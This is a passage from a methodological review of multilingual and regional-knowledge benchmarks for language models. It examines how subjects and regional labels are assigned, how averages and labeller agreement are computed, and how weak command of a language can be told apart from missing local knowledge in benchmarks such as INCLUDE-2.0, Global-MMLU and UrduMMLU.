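Comparing a model's law scores in Hindi and Swedish requires matching subjects between benchmarks. Thellmann and colleagues tried to match Estonian, Swedish and Danish exams with MMLU's 57 subjects and found no exact counterpart for any exam subject. Estonian school mathematics runs from basic algebra to university-level calculus, a range that MMLU divides among elementary, high-school and college mathematics. One Swedish test combines mathematics with physics. Estonian as a second language, which supplies 484 of the 1,614 Estonian items, has no MMLU counterpart at all.

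Thellmann and colleagues therefore compared only six broad groups: STEM, humanities, social sciences, business, medicine and other. As a check, they had GPT-5.2 assign 3,044 items to these groups, and it agreed with the reference labels on 85.1% of them. They attribute most of the disagreements to ambiguities in MMLU's groups. For example, MMLU puts law in the humanities, but it could as easily be a social science. Broad groups are the better choice here, but small differences between them mean little when the labels disagree on about 450 items.

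Groups with the same name can also contain different subjects. GPT-4o did better on the humanities (79.0%) than on STEM (74.2%) in INCLUDE, whereas nearly every capable model did much better on STEM in UrduMMLU. These results don't contradict each other, because the two benchmarks group subjects so differently. Romanou and colleagues count economics, geography and general knowledge towards the humanities score, and applied sciences, including education, journalism and social work, as STEM. Tabassum and colleagues limit the humanities to Urdu language, grammar and literature, Islamic studies, ethics and fine arts, and put education under social sciences.

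Even subjects with similar names can differ greatly in difficulty. Current affairs is the easiest subject in ParamBench, where the mid-sized Gemma3-27B scored 90.0%. In UrduMMLU, "Current & International Affairs" is one of the hardest, with a best score of about 78%. Tabassum and colleagues suggest that many of their questions concern events after the models' training data ends. Most ParamBench questions are much older.

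Tabassum and colleagues also compared nine subjects that UrduMMLU shares with MMLU-ProX, a translation of the harder MMLU-Pro into 29 languages. They cut the MMLU-ProX questions to four options so that random guessing would score the same on both. Gemma-4-31B scored 93.6% on mathematics in UrduMMLU and 68.3% in MMLU-ProX, probably because the MMLU-ProX questions are much harder than UrduMMLU's secondary-school ones. On sociology it scored 8.4 points higher in UrduMMLU, but MMLU-ProX has only 52 sociology questions in Urdu, so that gap could be luck. Tabassum and colleagues treat these gaps as descriptive and rightly draw no conclusion about translation from them.

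A benchmark builder can avoid having to match different countries' subject schemes by applying one scheme to every country from the start. In *EuraGovExam*, Kim, Gil and colleagues (2026) sort more than 8,000 civil-service exam questions from South Korea, Japan, Taiwan, India and the European Union into the same 17 domains. They gave 28 models that can read images each question only as a scanned picture. On average, the variance in a model's scores was about 2.5 times as large between regions as between domains. Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 95.5% on the questions from Taiwan and 69.2% on those from India.

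This result suggests that a breakdown by subject alone can mislead, but it doesn't show that region generally matters more than subject. The models had to read Japanese vertical text and Devanagari from images, which a text benchmark doesn't require. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that the regions differ in their mix of domains and in difficulty. A shared label helps readers find the questions on Korean and Indian law, but it doesn't make them equally hard. The 17 domains and five regions also make 85 cells with about 94 questions each, so a score of 50% in one cell has a margin of error of about 10 points.

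### Choosing between the two averages

A question-weighted average is not neutral, because it reflects how many items the builder happened to collect or chose to keep. Tabassum and colleagues withheld 8,946 STEM and social-science items from annotation to bring UrduMMLU closer to the school curriculum. Mainly as a result, the humanities grew from 28.5% of the collected items to 41.6% of the final benchmark. This affects the order of two models that are close together. With English instructions, their accuracies in the five domains give these overall scores:

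| Weighting of the domains | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Released benchmark | 83.0% | 82.5% |
| Mix of the items first collected | 85.8% | 85.9% |
| Equal weight for each domain | 86.0% | 86.6% |

The second row is based on the assumption that the removed items were as hard as the ones that stayed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leads only on the released mix, because it is better at the humanities. None of these gaps is large enough to matter to a user, so the two models are best regarded as tied overall, with different strengths.

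Equal domain weights give each item in a small domain more influence on the average. In UrduMMLU, Profession has 973 items and the humanities have 10,982, so one Profession item counts about as much as eleven humanities items. Equal weights also increase sampling error when one group is very small. A full INCLUDE language set has 50 STEM questions and 500 others. If a model scores 80% on both groups, the 95% margin of error on its average is 3.3 points when every question counts equally and 5.8 points when the two groups do.

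The question-weighted average is usually the better headline figure. Renaming or dividing subjects doesn't change it, and its margin of error is easy to calculate. A subject-weighted average makes sense when the builder has a reason to value each subject equally, such as a curriculum that gives them equal teaching time, but the builder should settle the list of subjects before testing any model. ParamBench's 21 subjects don't justify equal weights, since nothing suggests that music deserves four times the weight of law.

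Benchmark builders can still label items as finely as they like. Anyone can merge Karnatak music with percussion later, but if the released data label both only as "music", a researcher who wants to separate them has to relabel every music item. The published table can combine subjects into groups of about 400 items, enough for a margin of error of 5 points, and keep a smaller subject separate only if its score is far from the rest of its group.

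## What makes a question regional, and which regional domains are covered

To score local knowledge separately, a benchmark needs a rule for deciding which questions require it. Subject names are a poor guide, because a law exam can include a question on logic and a mathematics problem can depend on a local unit of measurement. Since 2024, three benchmarks have each used a different rule.

### Culturally sensitive questions in an American test

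One of the three rules comes from Global-MMLU, the version of MMLU in 42 languages (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024). Two hundred professional and volunteer annotators read 2,850 of the original English questions, 50 from each subject. They marked whether a correct answer depended on cultural knowledge (such as customs, beliefs or art), geographical knowledge or knowledge of a dialect. At least three people read each question, and a mark counted if at least half of them gave it. Questions with at least one mark that counted are *culturally sensitive*, and the rest are *culturally agnostic*.

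By this rule 28% of the questions are sensitive, but few of them concern the regions where the translated languages are spoken. The label separates these questions from universal ones without identifying a region. Western culture accounts for 86.5% of the cultural tags, and almost three quarters of the Western questions require knowledge of the United States. South Asian culture accounts for 4% and African culture for 1.1%. A model's score on the sensitive questions in Telugu or Swahili therefore mostly measures its knowledge of the United States.

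### From labels for exams to labels for items

INCLUDE avoids that problem because its questions come from exams that each country wrote for its own candidates. As with subjects, Romanou and colleagues gave each exam one regional label that applies to all its questions.

| INCLUDE label (2024) | Share of questions | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Region-agnostic | 34.4% | Subjects such as mathematics and physics |
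| Explicit | 18.8% | Laws, regulations, clinical guidelines, licences |
| Cultural | 16.4% | A region's own language, history and social norms |
| Implicit | 30.4% | Everything else that may need regional context, such as business practice |

World history counts as implicit, because countries teach it differently.

Labeling whole exams rather than individual questions puts some questions in the wrong group. Driving tests are labeled explicit, so a question about how braking distance grows with speed counts as regional knowledge although the answer is the same everywhere. The implicit group contains what is left over from the other groups, and it is almost twice as large as the cultural group. Romanou and colleagues list the exam-level labels among their limitations.

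For INCLUDE-2.0, Romanou and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label each item separately. An item is *region-conditional* if its correct answer depends on the country or its institutions. Otherwise, it is *region-agnostic* if it concerns universal knowledge, or *region-anchored* if it concerns a fixed fact about a particular place that globally distributed reference works usually record. The remaining items are *region-embedded*, a label meant for facts that appear mainly in local sources, such as folk customs or regional cooking.

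This order of steps probably classes grammar questions as region-embedded. A question on Hausa grammar, for example, has one fixed answer, is not universal science and is seldom covered in general reference works. Language and linguistics is the largest of the 29 subject domains in INCLUDE-2.0, with 28,000 items, or about 13% of the benchmark, so part of the embedded score may reflect command of a language's grammar rather than knowledge of local traditions.

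### Five hard cases

Applying the published definitions to five questions shows where the schemes differ.

| Question | Global-MMLU | INCLUDE (2024) | INCLUDE-2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway speed limit, asked in Spanish | Sensitive | Explicit | Conditional |
| Why Alexander the Great burned Persepolis | Sensitive | Cultural in a national history exam, implicit in a world history exam | Conditional by the paper's definition, probably anchored by the labelling instructions |
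| Year of the Battle of Waterloo | Sensitive | Cultural or implicit, again depending on the exam | Anchored |
| Name of a drum played in one region | Sensitive | Cultural | Embedded |
| Mathematics problem in Hindi | Agnostic | Agnostic | Agnostic |

The motorway speed limit is 120 km/h in Spain and 130 km/h in Argentina, so a question about it can't be answered without knowing the country. INCLUDE-2.0 has Spanish-language exams from 20 countries, and its prompt states which country each question comes from. A correct answer shows that the model knows that country's rule, but not which country it would assume if a user didn't name one.

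*Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) asked 32 models 44 questions in 12 languages, about things such as the emergency phone number or the legal drinking age, without naming a place. In languages other than English, about half of the responses included the American answer, although it was correct for the places concerned only 26% of the time. Usually the models added it to a correct local answer, but in 6.5% of responses it replaced the local answer. Among Spanish-speaking countries, the models favoured Spain, Mexico and Argentina over Honduras and Bolivia. A model could therefore pass a Bolivian driving exam and still give a Bolivian driver the Mexican rule when the question doesn't name a country.

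The Persepolis question comes from a member of the INCLUDE team, quoted in *Beyond translation*, a news article from EPFL, the Swiss university that led the project. A Persian account might present the burning of Persepolis as contempt for Persian culture, while a Greek one might call it revenge for Xerxes' invasion. The INCLUDE-2.0 paper classes disputed events as region-conditional, since the accepted answer can vary between national curricula. But the instructions given to GPT-5.5 list only examples such as laws, tax thresholds and school grading systems, not disputes. A labeller following them would probably call the question region-anchored, because the event is famous and no local rule is involved. Some questions with contested answers may therefore be in the category meant for settled facts.

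The battle question and the drum question each have one fixed answer, and they differ only in where a reader could find it. Romanou and colleagues describe this availability as a continuum, but the labels divide it into two categories based on the labeller's impression of what English reference works contain. Nobody counted documents or ran a search. A question's label can also change, for example after someone writes a thorough English article about the drum. Two questions about the same battle can get different labels if one asks for its year and the other for a minor commander named only in a local chronicle.

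All three schemes agree on the mathematics problem, but only if the labeller ignores its wording. A Hindi problem may give a price in lakhs (units of 100,000), and under the INCLUDE-2.0 instructions the labeller should ignore such details and consider the reasoning required. When Thellmann and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to label Nordic and Baltic benchmarks, they instructed it to treat miles, pounds and Fahrenheit as knowledge of North America, so a speed problem in miles would be sensitive. The INCLUDE-2.0 rule is better for measuring local knowledge, since any model that can solve the problem can almost certainly also give the length of a mile.

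### How well labellers agree

If careful people disagree about the labels, a score for each label means less. Researchers often report agreement as *kappa*, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

For INCLUDE-2.0, two people with expertise in AI labelled 100 items, 25 from each category, without seeing GPT-5.5's labels. According to the appendix, the two people agreed with each other with a kappa of 0.676 and with GPT-5.5 with a kappa of 0.727, so GPT-5.5 agreed with them slightly more than they agreed with each other. The main text instead gives 0.676 as the agreement between people and GPT-5.5. This is almost certainly a mistake, because the two people agreed on 76 of the 100 items, which matches the raw agreement of 0.760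 behind that kappa. On those 76 items, GPT-5.5 gave the same label as the people 89.5% of the time.

These figures are respectable, but they come from only 100 of more than 220,000 items, and the raw agreement between the two people has a margin of error of about eight points. Both worked from English translations, so they could judge whether a fact sounded obscure in English, but probably not how well known it is among speakers of Igala or Dogri.

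A low kappa doesn't always mean poor labels. Thellmann and colleagues recruited three professional native speakers for each of five languages to mark 100 items as culturally sensitive or agnostic. In Danish, all three agreed on 84% of the items, yet kappa was only 0.25. Of the 300 Danish ratings, 277 were "sensitive", because the items came from Denmark's citizenship and residence tests. Two people who each chose "sensitive" 92.3% of the time at random would agree on 0.923² + 0.077², or about 86%, of the items. The observed agreement between pairs was 89%, so there was little room above chance, and kappa came out low:

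(0.893 − 0.858) / (1 − 0.858) ≈ 0.25

Gwet's AC1, which is less affected by such lopsided samples, was 0.88. In Estonian, where about a fifth of the items were sensitive, all three labellers agreed on 91% of items and kappa was 0.83. Agreement was weakest in Norwegian, with full agreement on only 65% of questions from a public broadcaster's quiz and an AC1 of 0.60. Judged by kappa alone, a different language would have appeared weakest.

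Agreement fell when the same people had to classify the knowledge an item required as regional, cultural, dialect or none. All three gave the same answer for 269 of the 500 items, and they gave three different answers for 23. People can apparently tell that a question is local more easily than they can identify the kind of local knowledge it requires.

GPT-5.2 agreed with the majority of native speakers on 90.6% of the 500 items, but its agreement with people fell to 73.3% on a sample of Global-MMLU questions. It missed 38% of the questions that people had judged sensitive, often because the American assumption was implicit. An automatic labeller may therefore recognise that a question is about Denmark but overlook an unstated assumption that the setting is the United States.

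### The domains that builders choose

An exam-style benchmark can include regional content only where exams cover it. ParamBench includes music, yoga and archaeology because India examines future lecturers in those subjects, but the questions are not all equally regional. A question on how archaeologists date charcoal is the same anywhere, and English translations of the classic yoga texts are easy to find, whereas few English sources cover the stroke patterns of a regional drum. Whether a model failed on regional knowledge therefore cannot be judged from the subject name alone.

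BhashaBench covers Indian agriculture, law, finance and Ayurveda. Devane and colleagues report these accuracies for English and Hindi questions combined, in per cent:

| Domain | GPT-4o | Qwen3-235B | gpt-oss-120b | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 76.5 | 76.7 | 68.4 | 61.5 |
| Agriculture | 73.5 | 72.7 | 69.4 | 59.7 |
| Finance | 55.0 | 61.4 | 71.1 | 61.5 |
| Ayurveda | 59.7 | 58.2 | 52.8 | 46.0 |

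Devane and colleagues cite the gap between GPT-4o's scores in law and Ayurveda as evidence that models struggle with traditional Indian knowledge. The other three models' results support this, since all three score lowest in Ayurveda. Hard exam papers are an unlikely explanation, because Ayurveda has the highest share of questions classed as easy, at 53% against 44% for agriculture. But GPT-4o scores lowest in finance, and the gap between its law and finance scores has little to do with India, since much of the finance material is calculation.

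Indian law is highly specific to the country but comparatively easy for models. India's constitution and Supreme Court judgments are available in English, and lawyers discuss them at length online, while many Ayurveda texts are in Sanskrit and modern Indian languages. The models in the table date from 2024 and 2025 and are no longer current, so the table is better evidence of which domains were hard than of what models know now.

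Driving and citizenship tests add another kind of local content because they cover what a state expects of its residents. INCLUDE-2.0 has 7,081 items from vocational and licensing exams, about 3% of the total. Local content is more concentrated in citizenship tests. GPT-5.2 labelled 95.4% of the 668 Danish citizenship items used by Thellmann and colleagues as culturally sensitive. About a fifth are also time-sensitive, meaning that their wording refers to the present or to recent change, so some answer keys may become outdated.

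The share of local content also varies by language within a single benchmark. In the same labelling, 69% of INCLUDE's Lithuanian items but only 17% of its Estonian items were culturally sensitive. A model that did equally well on both sets would have shown far more local knowledge in Lithuanian. The difference reflects which exams volunteers could find in each country.

### What exams leave out

Exams test what institutions choose to teach, which leaves out much of a culture. They seldom cover everyday conduct, such as what to bring to a funeral or how to refuse food politely, and IndicParam may not represent everyday language. Even the performing and visual arts together make up less than 1% of INCLUDE-2.0 (1,903 items), although instruments and dances are standard examples of region-embedded knowledge.

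Other benchmarks start from daily life. *CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,696 human-written questions about 45 regions, on topics such as food preferences, each checked by five annotators. *CulturALL* (Lin, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) sets each question in a situation. In one, the model must work out which Chinese festival falls in late August, recall its customs and choose suitable flowers. The 2,610 items cover 14 languages and draw partly on the annotators' own experience.

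The best score on CulturALL was 44.5%, by Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search, against 37.9% for the same model without it. Scores were low partly because Lin and colleagues had annotators rework items that proved easy for three older models, then removed every item that all 15 of their test configurations answered correctly. The scores therefore don't show what share of everyday culture models know. The sources are also skewed, since some of the material about other countries came from Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network. Everyday questions are closer to what users need than exam questions, but exams have clearer rules and official answer keys, so neither type can replace the other.

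Minority traditions get less attention in exams because exam boards mostly follow a national syllabus. INCLUDE-2.0 covers unusually many languages, including 13 from Nigeria and 14 from India, but it has only 152 items in Esan, a Nigerian language, compared with 24,102 in Persian. All of Iran's items are in Persian, although millions of Iranians speak Azerbaijani or Kurdish at home. Questions in a minority language may also be about general school subjects, so the number of languages doesn't show how much of each community's own knowledge a benchmark covers.

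Disputed views are the worst fit for multiple-choice questions, because each question has only one accepted answer. A model that knows both accounts of Persepolis must still guess which one the examiner wanted. Romanou and colleagues warn that scoring against a single answer can reward one authority's view and penalise minority ones. They suggest reading a correct answer as a match with a stated regional context. This is sensible, but the score doesn't show which questions need that reading. Labelling contested questions would let testers leave them out.

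### Accuracy by label

Romanou and colleagues report the accuracy of each model on items in their original language. The table shows the four commercial models, with Gemma 4-31B, the best open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), in per cent:

| Model | Agnostic | Conditional | Anchored | Embedded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.1 | 77.7 | 86.4 | 75.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7 | 76.2 | 86.1 | 72.5 |
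| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.0 | 75.9 | 83.3 | 67.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 72.1 | 64.8 | 79.4 | 62.5 |
| Gemma 4-31B | 70.9 | 66.5 | 80.0 | 57.0 |

The commercial models average 83.8% on region-anchored items and 69.3% on region-embedded ones, a drop of 14.5 points. Corrected for blind guessing, these scores correspond to knowing about 78% and 59% of the answers, a gap of about 19 points. Open-weight models drop by 14.4 points on average, but the drop varies widely. Gemma 4-31B falls by 23 points, while the very small Tiny Aya Global falls by only 6, from 35.9% to 30.1%, because it is already near the chance level.

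Labelling errors could make the measured gap too small or too large. If a tenth of the items under each of the two labels belonged under the other, the measured gap would be 80% of the real one, which would be about 18 points. But GPT-5.5 may tend to call a fact obscure when it doesn't recognise it, which would put items that models fail in the embedded group and widen the gap. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge that the embedded category depends on a judgement about sources, and say that an independent measure of availability would help. One such measure would be how often each fact appears in English web text.

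All five models do better on anchored items than on region-agnostic ones, even though the agnostic items require no local knowledge. Language models are best at recalling documented facts, while many agnostic items require calculation or several steps of reasoning. Romanou and colleagues found the same with GPT-4o on the original INCLUDE, where mathematics and chemistry had the lowest average scores. A model can also get a mathematics problem wrong by misreading one word, but it may be able to answer a question about a famous battle just by recognizing a name.

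Difficulty is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because leading models score above 90% on MMLU in English, which includes plenty of science. Languages in which models score poorly lower the average for every label. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 94.3% in Turkish but 23.3% in Oromo, an Ethiopian language, and both count equally in the average. If the text extraction software garbled formulas, mathematics and chemistry scores would suffer most, although native speakers checked the extracted questions.

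The mix of subjects can even reverse a comparison between local and universal questions. In Global-MMLU, 45% of the culturally agnostic questions are in STEM, compared with 2.9% of the culturally sensitive ones. Consider a hypothetical model that scores 70% on STEM and 85% on everything else, but five points lower on questions that need cultural knowledge. Despite that penalty, it would score higher on the sensitive questions (79.6%) than on the agnostic ones (78.3%).

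Singh and colleagues saw this pattern in 2024, when the 14 models they tested were more accurate on average on the sensitive questions. The result was reversed in Global-MMLU Lite, a smaller version with 200 questions of each kind per language. Having the same number of each kind doesn't by itself change either average, so the reversal must come from which questions the smaller version contains. Newer models leave less room for any gap, since the top score listed in Artificial Analysis' *Global-MMLU-Lite Benchmark* is 93.2%, by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

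A fairer test keeps the subject the same and changes only the region. History allows this because many countries have exams in both national and world history. Using 11,148 history questions from INCLUDE, Romanou and colleagues found that GPT-4o did better on world history than on national history in every language with both kinds of exam except Telugu. This comparison removes the effect of calculation, but national exams may ask for finer detail than world history exams do.

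## Whether a low score means weak language or missing local knowledge

A model that names the wrong author for the Dogri work *Baba Jitto* may not have learned who wrote it, or it may have learned the fact but misinterpreted the question. Accuracy scores don't distinguish these errors. Developers need to, because the first calls for training on texts about Dogri literature, while the second calls for more Dogri text of any kind.

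### Labels for language and knowledge questions

The easiest approach is to mark which questions test language. In IndicParam, Maheshwari and colleagues label each item as either language understanding (linguistics and grammar) or general knowledge. About 12% of the items test language, but the share ranges from 27.8% in Rajasthani to 2.5% in Konkani, 0.6% in Gujarati and zero in Bodo.

In Gujarati, 0.6% is six items. Mistral-Small-3.1 got five of them right, Gemini-2.5-Flash (the best model overall) got two, and Gemma3-27B got none. The Wilson interval for two right answers out of six runs from 10% to 70%, so these scores are too imprecise to show how well a model knows Gujarati.

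The six Gujarati items still affect the overall result because the published averages weight every language equally, so one Gujarati item counts as much as 55 Rajasthani ones. Gemini-2.5-Flash averages 68.8% on language items in the published table, and 72.4% without Gujarati. The paper's text gives GPT-5's average on knowledge items as 54.8%, but the table's figures average 45.8%, so the text probably swaps two digits. GPT-5 averaged 52.5% on language items, so the text's figure makes it look better on knowledge items, while the table shows it did better on language items.

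Some labels look wrong too. A Gujarati item about the grammar of a compound word is labelled as knowledge, so Gujarati may have more than six language items. A Konkani item that asks what type of compound *kalokit* is has the same label. A Maithili question about the dominant mood of the poem *Ekavali Parinay* is labelled as language, although grammar alone isn't enough to answer it.

Even if every question were correctly labelled as testing language or knowledge, a low score could still reflect either weakness, because a model has to read Maithili to answer a knowledge question in Maithili. Some language questions also require little command of the language they are written in. One Dogri question asks for the smallest unit of language, which a model could have learned from an English linguistics textbook. GPT-5 scored 60.8% on language questions in Maithili and 41.4% on knowledge questions.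 This is weak evidence that it lost more marks to missing facts than to poor Maithili, because it may have misread some of the knowledge questions it got wrong.

### Separate question sets in English and Hindi

Another approach is to compare a model's scores in two languages. Devane and colleagues report that models consistently do better in English than in Hindi on BhashaBench. In Hindi, GPT-4o scored 7 to 10 points lower across all four domains, and DeepSeek-V3 scored 6 points lower in finance and 21 points lower in law.

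But the English and Hindi sets contain different questions. The English set has 52,494 items and the Hindi set has 21,672, so at least 30,822 English items have no Hindi counterpart. Devane and colleagues describe no step that pairs the remaining items. The Hindi questions may be harder, which could produce a 7-point gap.

Comparing two models' gaps between English and Hindi scores is more informative, because both models answered the same English set and the same Hindi set. In law, GPT-4o scored 8 points lower in Hindi than in English, and DeepSeek-V3 scored 21 points lower. Harder Hindi questions alone would be unlikely to lower one model's score so much more than the other's, so DeepSeek-V3 probably has a real weakness in Hindi. A benchmark builder could test this better by pairing the English and Hindi versions of the preliminary papers from India's civil-service exam, which are printed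 in both languages.

### The same question in two languages

For INCLUDE-2.0, Romanou and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to produce an English version of every item, then tested each model on both versions. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 79.7% in the original languages and 71.2% in English. The small Llama 3.1-8B did better in English, scoring 47.0% compared with 34.7% in the original languages.

With two versions, each item has four possible outcomes. The table shows them for items that concern a particular region, in per cent, worked out from the published accuracies:

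| Model | Right in both | Right only in the original | Right only in English | Wrong in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.3 | 13.6 | 3.8 | 17.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.2 | 11.6 | 4.4 | 18.8 |
| Gemma 4-31B | 53.2 | 11.7 | 7.8 | 27.3 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 40.9 | 12.7 | 15.3 | 31.1 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 19.9 | 13.0 | 24.0 | 43.1 |
| Blind guessing | 6.3 | 18.8 | 18.8 | 56.3 |

An item that a model gets right only in English translation suggests a language problem, because the model seems to have the fact. An item it gets wrong in both versions suggests that the fact is missing. An item it gets right only in the original language suggests either that the local wording helped the model recall the fact or that the translation spoiled the question.

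Lucky guesses make these categories less reliable. A model that doesn't know the answer in either language and guesses separately each time will miss both versions 9 times in 16 and get exactly one right 6 times in 16. Llama 3.1-8B missed both versions of 43.1% of the items, which implies that it was guessing on about 77% of them. Guessing would then put about 14% of all items in each of the "right only in" columns. That is enough to explain all of its successes in the original language alone, but only about 14 of the 24 points in the English-only column. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, guessing would put about 6% in each column, so luck could explain its 3.8% in English alone but not all of its 13.6% in the original language alone. These estimates are rough, since a model often makes the same wrong choice twice.

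The other models follow the same pattern. On regional items, all four commercial models scored higher in the original language, by 4.3 to 9.7 points, while 18 of the 20 open-weight models scored higher in English. For each pairing of a model and a language, Romanou and colleagues also compared the number of items answered correctly only in the original language with the number answered correctly only in English. The difference was statistically significant in 210 of the 355 pairings with commercial models, and 208 of those favoured the original language. It was significant in 855 of the 1,800 pairings with open-weight models, and 674 of those favoured English.

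Open models seem to struggle mostly with the language in general. Among the items that Llama 3.1-8B answered correctly in English, it missed, in the original language, 57.5% of the regional ones and 54.2% of the region-agnostic ones, such as mathematics and physics. No model's miss rate was more than 5.8 points higher on regional items. Guessing may explain part of that gap. If regional items are harder for a model, more of its correct English answers are lucky guesses, and a new guess in the original language has a 75% chance of being wrong.

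### What translation adds and removes

Comparing two versions of an item works only if they are equally hard apart from the language. Region-agnostic items offer a check, because physics should not be easier in Kazakh than in English. The table shows how many points each commercial model gained from the original language, by the regional label of the items:

| Model | Agnostic | Conditional | Anchored | Embedded |
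|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +5.6 | +8.0 | +4.7 | +11.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | +2.7 | +4.6 | +3.6 | +9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +1.0 | +8.2 | +1.1 | +6.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −1.1 | +0.4 | −1.0 | +6.8 |

Three of the four models did better in the original language even on region-agnostic items. The most likely reason is translation errors, since Romanou and colleagues did not have people check every translation. Some models may also have seen the original questions during training.

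For region-anchored items, the gain from using the original language is within a point of the gain on region-agnostic items, so the original language does not make well-documented facts about a place easier for these models to recall. For region-embedded items, the gain is 5 to 8 points larger, which is the best evidence in INCLUDE-2.0 that models recall some local facts more easily in the local language.

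Part of that gain could still come from language questions with the embedded label, which translate badly. A question about synonyms can end up with two identical options in English. Translation can also give the answer away. One Rajasthani item in IndicParam asks what *bugchau* means, and the correct answer is a cloth bag for women's clothes. The question still works if the translator leaves *bugchau* as it is, but translating it as "cloth bag" reveals the answer. Recalculating the gains without the language and linguistics items would show how much those items contribute.

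### Questions missed in both languages

Romanou and colleagues call an item *knowledge-dark* if a group of 23 models scores at or below chance on both versions of it. Of the region-anchored and region-embedded items, 13.6% are knowledge-dark. The share is much higher for Ghana (34.2% of 5,708 items) and Nigeria (30.0% of 8,406). Qatar has the highest share, 37.5%, but only 259 items.

Dark items can have causes other than missing knowledge. When a group of models scores far below chance on an item, the models are agreeing on a wrong answer. They may share a misconception, or the answer key may be wrong. In Qatar, 32.8 of the 37.5 points come from items where the models scored significantly below chance, so someone should check those keys before blaming the models. In Ghana, the dark items divide about equally between those at chance and those below it.

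Translation is a bigger problem for the Ghanaian and Nigerian items. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the best model overall in the original languages, scored only 29.6% in Jju, a Nigerian language. If GPT-5.5 reads Jju as poorly, its English translations will contain errors, and models can fail those items in English even if they know the fact. The evidence that models lack local knowledge is therefore weakest in some of the languages where they score lowest.

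### Model size and shared languages

Larger models might be expected to lose less when a question is not in English. Romanou and colleagues tested this with a regression on the answers of open-weight models to region-agnostic items. For a model of average size, moving from English to the original language would turn an accuracy of 60% into about 51%. They found no reliable evidence that the loss shrinks with size, but the uncertainty was wide enough to allow either a widening or a strong narrowing. Their accuracies by model family lean towards narrowing:

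| Family | Smaller model | English lead (points) | Larger model | English lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8B | 16.3 | 70B | 10.1 |
| Aya Expanse | 8B | 16.5 | 32B | 13.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 4B | 9.2 | 27B | 4.0 |
| Qwen 3 | 8B | 9.6 | 32B | 7.3 |
| Apertus | 8B | 9.2 | 70B | 9.2 |

The lead shrinks in four of the five families and stays the same in Apertus, a Swiss model. Five families are too few to settle the question.

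The gain from using the original language also varies between countries with the same language. On regional questions, averaged over 22 models, the original wording raised scores by 3.6 points on Chinese questions from mainland China but lowered them by 1.2 on those from Hong Kong. Hong Kong's traditional characters may explain part of that difference. The original wording raised scores by 0.1 points on Arabic questions from Egypt and lowered them by 3.5 on those from the United Arab Emirates, although exams in both countries normally use standard written Arabic. A single measure of a model's Arabic ability can't explain this difference, so the questions themselves must differ in how much the original wording helps.

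### Subtracting the language gap

*The Masked Advantage* tests 79 models in 13 languages, using 2,058 culture-agnostic questions from Global-MMLU and between 73 and 1,000 culture-specific questions, mostly from local exams, for each language. A model's score gap between languages on the culture-agnostic questions should reflect only how well it handles each language. The gap on the culture-specific questions should also reflect any advantage in recalling local facts in the local language. The paper subtracts the first gap from the second, which should leave only that advantage.

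The study measures the gaps with a *one-parameter item response model*, also called the Rasch model. Each question gets one number for its difficulty, *b*, and each language model gets an ability, *θ*, for every combination of question set and language. The probability of a right answer is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

If a model's ability equals a question's difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance is 73% if its ability is one unit above the difficulty, 88% if two units above, and 27% if one unit below. The study assumes that a question is equally difficult in every language, so it attributes any change in accuracy between languages to the model's ability.

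On culture-agnostic questions, every model did better in English than in any of the local languages, by 0.79 units on average. A gap of that size would turn 80% accuracy in English into 64% in the local language. On culture-specific questions, models did better in Chinese (+0.48) and French (+0.42) than in English, but usually did better in English than in the other languages. After subtracting the gap on culture-agnostic questions, the local language had the advantage in 98% of the combinations of model and language. *The Masked Advantage* concludes that models often have local knowledge that their weak command of the language hides.

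The 98% is less convincing than it looks, because the subtraction can produce an advantage where none exists. Take an invented model that fails to understand 35% of all questions in the local language, guesses on those, and knows exactly the same facts in both languages:

| Question set | English | Local language | Gap in ability units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culture-agnostic | 85% | 64% | −1.16 |
| Culture-specific | 55% | 44.5% | −0.42 |

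Subtracting gives +0.74 in favour of the local language, although this model has no advantage there. Failing to understand a question lowers the expected score more when the model would otherwise have had an 85% chance of answering correctly than when it would have had a 55% chance. For Telugu and Nepali, the study reports average gaps of −1.22 and −0.27, which give an advantage of +0.95. The false advantage shrinks to about +0.26 if the invented model scores 70% on agnostic questions in English, so its size depends on how much harder the culture-specific questions are.

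The item response model does not correct for this. It estimates a separate ability for each language model on each question set, so the difficulties of the two sets are not on a common scale. Within a set, ability is almost exactly accuracy on another scale, with an average correlation of 0.996. The formula also does not account for guessing, which gives about 25% accuracy even when a language model understands none of the questions.

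Translation pushes the result in the same direction, because the agnostic questions were translated from English into the local language and the culture-specific questions from the local language into English. If translation lowers a model's performance by 0.2 units, the agnostic gap moves 0.2 towards English and the culture-specific gap moves 0.2 towards the local language, which adds 0.4 to the apparent advantage. In INCLUDE-2.0 all the translations are from the original language into English, so most of this effect should cancel when the agnostic gap is subtracted.

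The direct results on culture-specific questions are more solid. Misunderstanding a question in the local language can only lower the score in that language, so it can't explain why models scored higher in Chinese and French than in English, or why GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored higher in the local language for most languages. Bad English translations could explain it, but native speakers rated the translations and the study kept only those with the top mark. Before that filtering, the share of items with serious errors ranged from 0% in Telugu to 7% in Nepali.

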